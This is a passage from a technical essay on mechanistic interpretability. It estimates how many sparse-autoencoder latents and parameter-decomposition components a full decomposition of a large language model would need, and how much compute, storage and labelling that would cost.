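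More recent public dictionaries cover more layers but have fewer latents each. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have one with about a million. Google DeepMind (2025) promoted the release as offering "full coverage", meaning tools for every model in the family, not a latent for every feature. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the dictionaries with 262,000 latents to most users, so their size partly reflects convenience.

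### How reconstruction improves with size

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that a GPT-4 dictionary leaves unexplained. With n latents in total and k active on each token, it is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. For 128 active latents, the formula gives about 23 per cent unexplained with 16 million latents, 20 per cent with a billion and 18 per cent with a trillion. The unexplained share would not fall below about 17.7 per cent however large the dictionary was.

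Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. If the remainder is noise, a complete catalogue doesn't need to include it. If it is structure that sparse latents can't express, no dictionary of sparse latents would be complete. The formula is least reliable at the largest sizes, which are tens of thousands of times larger than any dictionary they trained.

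With the number of active latents held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A dictionary large enough for a model from 2024 would therefore probably be too small for a larger model.

### Which concepts are missing

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage with lists of known concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five strongest latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, using other texts that activate it. A person judged whether any description named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. A description such as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely passed.

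This test can miss a latent that is active on a different token or ranks sixth. The generous standard can overstate coverage, because it can credit a concept with a latent that also responds to other concepts.

One of the lists was the boroughs of London. Sonnet could name all of them, and tens of individual streets in many of them, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary. The dictionary therefore lacked dedicated latents for some information the model had learned. The reconstruction may still have contained that information, because several latents together can identify a concept. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

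Whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested between 100 and 200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). The chance of finding a latent rose from near 0 to near 100 per cent as a name became more frequent, and it passed 50 per cent at roughly the same frequency in all four categories.

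This threshold moved with the size of the dictionary. In each of the three dictionaries, it was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This gives a simple rule:

number of live latents needed ≈ 1 / frequency of the concept.

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, by which the n-th most common item in a population has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary of M latents contains roughly the M most common concepts, its rarest concept has a frequency proportional to 1/M. Zipf's law doesn't explain why the constant should be close to 1, which is only an observation. The constant also depends on how they measured frequency. They searched for the exact word, which overcounts a concept when its word has another meaning,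 as "lead" does, and misses descriptions that don't use the word.

### From frequency to dictionary size

The next table applies the rule to dictionaries as large as the capacity-based estimates for models with about a trillion parameters or more. The third column assumes a training text of 10 trillion tokens.

| Live latents | Rarest concept covered, once in | Occurrences in training | Comparison |
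|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 12 million tokens | 830,000 | Largest Sonnet dictionary |
| 64 million | 64 million tokens | 160,000 | Ceiling for rank-one components |
| 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion tokens | 8,300 | Median estimate of mechanisms |
| 42 billion | 42 billion tokens | 240 | Ceiling for chosen pairs of features |
| 175 billion | 175 billion tokens | 57 | Ceiling for remembered items |

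One commenter estimated 500 million features for a model of Sonnet's presumed size. That number would correspond to concepts that appear once in 500 million tokens.

The last two rows are close to the limit of what a model could learn from such a text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored much less when each fact appeared only 100 times. If 100 occurrences are about the minimum, the rarest concept a model can learn appears once in 100 billion tokens, and the frequency rule gives a dictionary of 100 billion latents. The rule and the capacity ceilings give similar upper figures from very different assumptions. The agreement is only rough because the rule counts latents in one layer, while the ceilings count mechanisms in a whole model.

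Templeton and colleagues did not estimate the total number of features, but thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short", even for the middle layer alone. Two orders of magnitude above 12 million is 1.2 billion. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a full map of the concepts in a frontier model may require "billions or trillions of features". Billions of features in one layer would be consistent with the frequency rule. With a trillion latents in one layer, the rarest concepts would appear only ten times in 10 trillion tokens, so a total in the trillions is more plausible as a sum over many layers.

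The limits on computation suggest that smaller models need a smaller dictionary. By the earlier counting argument, one MLP in Llama 3 70B can compute 35 to 67 million arbitrary ANDs if each parameter holds one or two bits. A layer in the middle of the model receives the outputs of 40 MLPs, so at most 1.4 to 2.7 billion of these ANDs could reach it. In a dictionary of 10 billion latents trained on that layer, most latents would have to be something else, such as combinations that follow a regular pattern or finer divisions of the same features.

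All the rows after the first are extrapolations. Templeton and colleagues tested the rule with between 1 and 12 million live latents, and the last row is almost 15,000 times the upper end of that range.

Even checking which latents are alive gets harder at this scale. A working latent that is active on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43 per cent chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and would then be counted as dead. Some of the latents counted as dead in the largest Sonnet dictionary could therefore have represented very rare features. A researcher would need a sample of several billion tokens to check a latent that is active once in a billion.

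### Splitting and absorption

The frequency rule gives the size of a dictionary, which need not equal the number of features. The two differ partly because of feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest Sonnet dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

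The number of live latents also grew elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so splitting would account for the whole increase if every concept had split as much as San Francisco did. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in that part of the smallest one. An increase in latents is therefore a mixture of new features and finer versions of old ones, and nobody has measured the proportions across a whole dictionary.

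If the model uses only the general feature, splitting makes the number of latents an overestimate of the number of features. But if the model treats the eleven versions differently, the larger count is closer to the truth. To find out which is true, a researcher would have to intervene on each latent and compare the effects.

Absorption is a related problem, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. Suppose a model represents a dog by adding an "animal" direction and a perpendicular "dog" direction, each with strength 1. A dictionary that matched the model would use two active latents with a total strength of 2. Training can lower the penalty by giving the "dog" latent a direction halfway between the two. That latent alone, with strength √2 ≈ 1.41, reconstructs the activations exactly. The "animal" latent then stays off whenever the text is about dogs, although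 the model still represents the dog as an animal.

If the same thing happens for cats, horses and every other common animal, the dictionary contains the "animal" feature many times, each time mixed into something more specific. This makes the count of latents too high, because many of them partly repeat one another. A general feature may also have no reliable latent of its own, so a list of the latents could leave it out. Absorption also makes a dictionary less trustworthy for monitoring, since an inactive "animal" latent doesn't show that the animal feature is absent.

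Dead latents also inflate a dictionary's nominal size. The largest Sonnet dictionary has 34 million latents, but only 12 million are live, so the nominal figure overstates its working size almost threefold. The 12 million is a count of live latents, not of understandable features, as Adler and Shavit describe it. Templeton and colleagues tested how easy latents are to explain using random samples of about a hundred, and OpenAI reports that many of the GPT-4 latents activate with no clear pattern.

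### Curved families of features

Some properties vary continuously, and a model might represent them along a curve instead of a single direction. For example, it might represent the time of year as a circle, since December is next to January. Templeton and colleagues consider such families of features, which they call feature manifolds, quite plausible.

A sparse autoencoder can cover a circle with very few latents if several can be active together. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another are enough, because every point on the circle is a combination of the two nearest ones. But a combination needs two active latents, and the penalty favours one. With only one active at a time, the dictionary needs many latents spaced around the circle. If there are n of them, the average unexplained share of the squared length is about

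π² / (3n²).

Eighteen latents leave 1 per cent of the circle unexplained, and 180 leave 0.01 per cent. The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so there is always some reason to add more latents.

The effect is much larger for families that vary in several ways at once. If five independent circles always appear together, a dictionary with five active latents needs 18 latents for each circle, or 90 in total, to reduce the error to 1 per cent. With only one active latent, it needs a latent for every combination, which is 18⁵ or about 1.9 million. A few families like this could take up most of a dictionary of the sizes trained so far. The number of latents would then be far higher than the number of features, and the dictionary could leave out rare features it would otherwise have included.

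### Different sizes, different units

A dictionary's latents do not reliably stay the same when its size or the random starting point of its training changes. If latents were a model's true features, a dictionary that was larger than necessary would contain the same latents as a smaller complete one and leave its extra capacity unused, and training from different starting points would return the same set. Shi and colleagues list both problems among the documented failures of these methods, as non-canonicity and seed instability.

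The San Francisco latents illustrate why dictionaries of different sizes divide a topic differently. Each division is a reasonable way to reconstruct the activations with the latents available, and the largest dictionary's isn't obviously better than the smallest's. Whether the count levels off can also depend on the researcher's settings, as it did for Bereska and colleagues.

The number of active latents has the same weakness, because it is largely a choice. McDougall and colleagues trained different dictionaries to use about 10, 50, 100 or 150 active latents. Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300 on an average token, but that figure doesn't settle the missing value of k in the formulas for storage. Because of non-convergence, a dictionary's size can't be treated as a count until someone specifies how finely to divide the features and how accurate the reconstruction must be. Non-convergence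 doesn't consistently bias the estimate upward or downward.

### Repeats across layers

Covering a whole model means covering every layer, so researchers often add up the dictionary sizes across layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each of 26 layers, for a total of 425,984. Between about 10,700 and 31,100 of these latents changed activity when the researchers altered a single input. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, one residual-stream dictionary of 262,000 latents per layer gives a total of about 16 million.

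Such totals count many features more than once, because a feature that the model computes early can stay in the residual stream and appear in dozens of dictionaries. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, latents from different layers often represented nearly the same concept. They had to select latents layer by layer and exclude any that resembled those they had already chosen.

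A dictionary for only one layer has the opposite bias, since it omits features that the model computes in later layers or no longer needs. If each of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B needed a billion latents, the whole model would need between one billion, if all layers shared the same features, and 80 billion, if they shared none.

A model may also spread one feature over several layers, each of which adds a part of it. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. They chose the residual stream partly because it sums the contributions of all earlier layers, but a dictionary on a middle layer still misses what later layers add. Parts of one feature can then appear as separate features in different layers' dictionaries, which again makes the total too high.

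### Could a dictionary be smaller?

A dictionary with more structure might cover the same concepts with far fewer latents. For example, a model that represents a thousand places and a thousand professions can represent a million combinations of them, such as "a baker in Lyon". A flat dictionary would need a million latents to give each combination its own, but a dictionary that combines a place latent with a profession latent would need only 2,000.

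The usual penalty favours the flat dictionary, which needs only one active latent where the smaller dictionary needs two. But both descriptions take the same number of bits. Picking one latent out of a million takes about 20 bits, while picking one place out of a thousand and one profession out of a thousand takes about 10 bits each. A penalty based on bits would therefore be less biased towards a separate latent for every combination. Bricken and colleagues looked for an information-based measure of dictionary quality, but had found no satisfactory measure of any kind by the time they published.

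Other methods target particular kinds of repetition. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on its own. A general latent such as "animal" then has to work even when the "dog" latent is unavailable, which makes absorption less likely. McDougall and colleagues also trained crosscoders, in which one latent can help reconstruct several layers, so a feature that persists through four layers can take up one latent instead of four. Their crosscoders cover only four layers of each model and have at most about a million latents, so they don't show how small a complete dictionary could be.

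A researcher interested in one subject might also need only a small dictionary. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the frequency rule depends on the model's training text or the autoencoder's, because the two were very similar. If it depends on the autoencoder's, a dictionary trained mainly on chemistry could find rare elements with far fewer latents. Covering everything would still require a dictionary for every subject.

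Structure shrinks a dictionary most when concepts are combinations of more general ones. It helps much less with arbitrary facts about individual things. "Bridge" and "San Francisco" don't uniquely identify the Golden Gate Bridge, because the Bay Bridge is in San Francisco too, so a complete dictionary has to include something that distinguishes them. How much smaller a structured dictionary could be therefore depends on how much of a model's knowledge consists of such facts, which nobody has measured for a large model.

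## What a full decomposition would cost in compute

A larger dictionary takes more computation per token, and its rarest latents need more text to learn from. Training compute therefore grows roughly with the square of the dictionary's size, so if two estimates of the number of features differ by a factor of 10, the corresponding compute estimates differ by a factor of about 100.

### The cost of one dictionary

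Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder with M latents on a layer of width w. The encoder and the decoder each have w × M weights. Applying one weight to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so running both parts takes 4wM operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about another 8wM. The total is

12 × w × M operations per token.

The frequency rule gives the amount of text. The rarest of M latents is active about once in M tokens, so if training needs r examples of it, the text must have r × M tokens. The cost for one layer is then

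12 × w × r × M².

The value of r is a guess, and the compute required is proportional to it. The examples below use r = 1,000. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained their 16 million GPT-4 latents on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent.

### A 70-billion-parameter example

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The next table compares this with the compute needed for dictionaries for all 80 of its layers, each 8,192 wide. The first three dictionary sizes are the competing estimates from the discussion of Claude 3 Sonnet.

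| Latents per layer | Tokens needed | Operations, one layer | Operations, 80 layers | Compared with training the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | 8.5 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ | 0.09 times |
| 67 million | 67 billion | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6 times |
| 500 million | 500 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 310 times |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1,200 times |

All of these compute figures are calculated, not measured. The highest of the three estimates is about 60 times the lowest and implies about 3,500 times as much compute. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 1,000 chips could train the dictionaries with 8.5 million latents in about 16 days. Training the dictionaries with 500 million latents would take 100,000 chips a year and a half.

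Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had, and wrote that the field would need far more efficient algorithms. By this formula, the decomposition takes more compute than training did once it exceeds about 28 million latents per layer, which is fewer than the 34 million in their largest dictionary.

The table assumes that every layer needs its own dictionary of the stated size. If the 500 million features were instead divided among the 80 layers without repeats, the total compute would fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵, or about four times the training compute. That total still allows 500 billion tokens for the rarest features.

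The formula also stops making sense for extremely large dictionaries. With 15 billion latents and r = 1,000, training the dictionary would take 15 trillion tokens, all the text in the example. The model itself would have learned any rarer feature from fewer than 1,000 examples.

### Storage

With 500 million latents per layer, the 80 dictionaries would have 6.6 × 10¹⁴ weights, about 9,300 times as many as the model. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 1.3 petabytes. With 8.5 million latents per layer, the dictionaries would take up 22 terabytes, still 158 times the size of the model.

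Training a dictionary takes more memory than storing it. The usual method keeps a gradient and two running averages alongside each weight, which comes to about 16 bytes per weight at 32-bit precision. A dictionary of 500 million latents for a single layer would then need 131 terabytes, the full memory of more than 1,600 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Researchers often save a model's activations to disk so that they can train several dictionaries on them. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2. For Llama 3 70B, the activations of all 80 layers take 1.3 megabytes per token, so 500 billion tokens would need about 660 petabytes. Rerunning the model whenever its activations are needed would be easier. One pass over the 500 billion tokens takes 7 × 10²² operations, and even a separate pass for each layer would add less than 1 per cent to the compute needed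 to train the dictionaries.

### Labelling every latent

A trained dictionary gives each latent a direction but no label. Researchers usually label a latent by giving a language model some passages on which it is active and asking for a description. They then use another prompt to test whether the description predicts where the latent is active in new text.

Suppose labelling and testing take 5,000 tokens per latent, using a model with 70 billion parameters. Each latent then takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations. With 8.5 million latents in each of the 80 layers, labelling would take 4.8 × 10²³ operations, almost as many as training the dictionaries. With 500 million per layer, it would take 2.8 × 10²⁵, about 1.4 per cent of the compute needed to train them. Labelling compute grows in proportion to the number of latents, while training compute grows with the square of that number, so labelling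 takes a larger share of the total when the dictionaries are small.

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the labels would cost about $3.4 million for the smaller dictionaries and $200 million for the larger ones. People could not write the labels instead, because even the smaller dictionaries would take 5,700 person-years at one minute per latent and 2,000 working hours a year.

A good score for a description is also weak evidence that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with partly frozen random weights scored 0.87 for automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A causal test, such as removing a latent and rerunning the model on 100 passages of 500 tokens, would be more convincing but would take about ten times as much computation as labeling it. For 500 million latents per layer, these tests would take about 44 times as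 much computation as training the model.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. It treats all the parameters as one long vector, and the components have to add up to that vector. Each component should also be as simple as possible.

The earliest version was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each APD component is a vector as long as the network's whole parameter list. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that each component therefore takes as much memory as the network. A thousand components need a thousand times the network's memory. APD also requires the researcher to choose in advance how many components are active on each input, and it recovered the right mechanisms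 in toy models only for a narrow range of settings.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) reduces memory use by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, each stored as just two vectors. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms in superposition.

SPD also trains an auxiliary network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance on every input, as a number g between 0 and 1. A subcomponent must stay at full strength if g is 1, but if g is 0, its strength can be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the model's output. During training, SPD picks random strengths between g and 1 and compares the resulting output with the original. It penalises large values of g, so a subcomponent counts as important only if the output depends on it.

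The random strengths matter because two components can cancel each other. Suppose one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all unimportant components together could wrongly label both as unimportant. SPD tests many combinations, so it should count both as important, because removing only one changes the output by 5.

SPD worked on all the toy models used for APD and on two harder ones, but it had not yet decomposed a full language model.

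### A decomposition of a small language model

In May 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and their collaborators published a version that does work on a small language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls it adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of strengths that the values of g allow.

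Random combinations can easily miss such damage. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. With random strengths, the shifts mostly cancel and leave a typical change of about 0.09. An adversary that removes only the downward shifts changes the output by 5. In a decomposition trained without an adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random.

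Requiring complete protection against the adversary would be too strict, however, because inactive circuits in superposition always produce some interference. An adversary could make that interference add up by removing only the circuits that push in one direction. VPD therefore limits how closely the adversary can tailor its choices to individual inputs. This problem could become harder in larger models, because the typical effect of random strengths grows with the square root of the number of inactive subcomponents, while the worst case grows in proportion to that number.

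The target model has four layers, a width of 768 and 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not the embedding table. Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On an average token, 205 mattered, or about 2 per cent of those in use.

The 38,912 subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers in total. APD would have needed 1.1 trillion numbers for the same number of components, because each component would have contained 28 million.

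The number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when VPD started with anywhere from half to four times as many as in the main run. By contrast, the activation-based dictionaries trained on the same model kept splitting their latents as they grew. The random and adversarial tests discourage splitting because, if VPD replaced one mechanism with many narrow copies, the tests would partly switch on the copies it marked as unimportant, and together these would distort the output.

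This makes the size of a decomposition easier to choose than the size of a dictionary, but the number of subcomponents still depends on the method's settings. The training objective penalises subcomponents that matter on many tokens. If the penalty is too weak, VPD returns fewer subcomponents, and more of them do several unrelated jobs.

The decomposition is also incomplete. Using only the subcomponents marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its original training. When the other subcomponents were given random strengths, it did about as well as it had after 27 per cent. The adversary could still seriously damage the predictions when it had more time to search. After 160 steps, the difference from the original predictions was 30 times as large as after 20.

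### Explaining one prediction

Understanding what the subcomponents do together takes further computation. In one case study, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a separate optimisation for that prompt, and it kept 150 subcomponents.

A search without the adversary used less compute and kept only six subcomponents. These six were an incomplete explanation because they left out subcomponents that suppress other words. The model gave "her" a probability of 0.895 with only the six active, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary set the strengths of the other subcomponents.

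For "The prince lost", the full search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which it also kept for the princess prompt. A catalogue could therefore reuse some work across similar prompts. But the graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, not what function each computes, so 150 labels don't explain how the computation works. Some of the automatic labels were also wrong or incomplete. For example, one left out that a subcomponent responds mainly to tokens near the start of a text.

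Many mechanisms probably involve several matrices, so researchers also have to group subcomponents into larger components. The published method counts how often each pair of subcomponents is important on the same token. About 10,000 subcomponents give up to 100 million counts, and 350 million subcomponents would give about 10¹⁷ possible counts, although most would be zero and would not need storing.

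### What VPD cost, and what a trillion parameters would cost

The published settings are enough to estimate how much compute the run used. VPD trained for 400,000 steps, each on 64 passages of 512 tokens, or 13 billion tokens in total. The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed, and accounts for about half of the computation. Most of the rest comes from running the decomposed model four times per step, once with random strengths and three times with adversarial strengths.

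Together, these take about 7 billion operations per token, or 9 × 10¹⁹ for the run. Training the original model on 52 billion tokens took about 2 × 10¹⁹, so decomposing it took roughly four times as much compute as training it. That covers only the final run, and a new model usually needs several trial runs to find good settings.

If the ratio stayed at four, decomposing a dense trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The same 100,000 chips could finish in about four months. Decomposing Llama 3 70B would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly fewer than dictionaries with 67 million latents on every layer would take.

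A constant ratio depends on several assumptions, starting with the number of subcomponents. The small model has one subcomponent in use for about every 2,800 decomposed parameters. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would have 350 million. But a rank-one matrix in a wider model has longer vectors, so each subcomponent might account for more parameters. The small model's 28 million decomposed parameters are enough to specify about 11,000 rank-one matrices with arbitrary directions, and the decomposition has 90 per cent of that number in use. A trillion parameters in matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 would be enough to specify about 61 million, so at 90 per cent the larger model would have about 55 million subcomponents.

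The two patterns would require very different amounts of compute, because the auxiliary network has to output a value for every subcomponent on every token. Suppose the network's width stays in proportion to the model's, and VPD starts with twice as many subcomponents as it keeps. For a trillion-parameter model, the network's last matrix would then have about 2.4 trillion parameters if VPD kept 55 million subcomponents, and about 15 trillion if it kept 350 million. The ratio can stay roughly constant only in the first case.

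The amount of text needed could also grow faster than the extrapolation assumes. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as in use if it mattered at least once in a million tokens, so even the rarest mattered about 13,000 times in the 13 billion tokens VPD used. A larger model may have much rarer mechanisms. If VPD again used a quarter as many tokens as training did, a mechanism that mattered less than about once in 290 million tokens would get fewer than 13,000 examples.

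The extrapolation also assumes that three adversarial steps are still enough, although Bushnaq and colleagues expect deeper models to need more, and that a decomposition of the same quality would be acceptable, which is doubtful for a method meant to provide full coverage. The trillion-parameter model has about 35,000 times as many parameters to decompose as the small one, so the estimate of 4 × 10²⁶ could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

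### Skipping inactive latents

Most latents are inactive on any one token, so most of the 12wM operations multiply by zero. Specialised programs called sparse kernels skip these operations. The encoder still has to calculate every latent's activation to determine which are active, which takes 2wM operations. Sparse kernels can therefore reduce the compute by at most a factor of six. For the dictionaries with 500 million latents, that would be a reduction from 310 times the compute used in training to about 52 times.

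Sparse kernels don't help VPD in the same way. Its tests deliberately leave unimportant subcomponents partly switched on, so training cannot skip them.

A routed dictionary divides its latents into groups. A small network sends each token to one group, as in a mixture-of-experts model, and only that group's latents are checked. Templeton and colleagues suggested this approach to make larger dictionaries feasible. With 64 equal groups and sparse kernels, the compute needed for 500 million latents per layer would fall by a factor of 384, to about 80 per cent of the compute used to train the model.

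That saving depends on the features separating neatly into groups. A feature such as "the text is in French" can occur with almost any subject, so many groups would need their own copy of it. If a tenth of the latents had to be in every group, the 64 groups would reduce the encoder's compute by a factor of only about 9. The copies would also need labels, and someone would have to recognise that the copies represent the same feature.

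### Sharing latents across layers

Sharing one dictionary across layers reduces the number of labels, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for training. In a crosscoder that covers 80 layers, each latent has separate encoder and decoder vectors for every layer. A crosscoder with 500 million latents therefore has as many weights as 80 separate dictionaries of that size and takes as many operations per token, although it would need 500 million labels instead of 40 billion.

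If each feature kept the same direction in every layer, one set of vectors could serve the whole residual stream. This would cut the compute needed to train the decomposition by a factor of up to 80, to about four times the compute needed to train the model. Any feature that changed direction between layers would need extra latents.

Changing the training objective might reduce compute more. In one case described by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder assigned 593 latents to a direction that had almost no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output assigned it two. If this objective made dictionaries ten times smaller overall, the dense compute would fall by a factor of 100, provided the frequency rule still held. The objective also requires running the rest of the model on every training token. For Llama 3 70B,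 that adds at most about a third to the compute per token with 8.5 million latents, and much less with larger dictionaries.

### Decomposing only one domain

Limiting a dictionary to one kind of text can reduce its size and the amount of text it needs. Suppose a domain contains a hundredth of the features, and each is a hundred times as common there as in general text. The dictionary could then be a hundred times smaller and be trained on a hundred times fewer tokens, which would take 10,000 times less compute. In the 500-million-latent example, training dictionaries for one such domain on all 80 layers would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 3 per cent of the compute used to train the model.

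If the domains shared no features, covering all 100 this way would take about three times as much compute as training, instead of 310 times as much. But features for general grammar and common facts would appear in nearly all of the domains, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) apply the same idea to parameter decomposition, which they say needs vast compute for large models. Their method looks only for components that process chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-block transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7 per cent of the compute used for the model's published decomposition. In a 12-block transformer, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on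 other inputs.

Decomposing 14 domains at 7 per cent each would take about as much compute as decomposing the whole model once. The targeted method therefore saves the most compute when a researcher already knows which behaviour to study. If the aim is to find behaviours nobody thought to look for, the relevant mechanisms may still be in the catch-all component.
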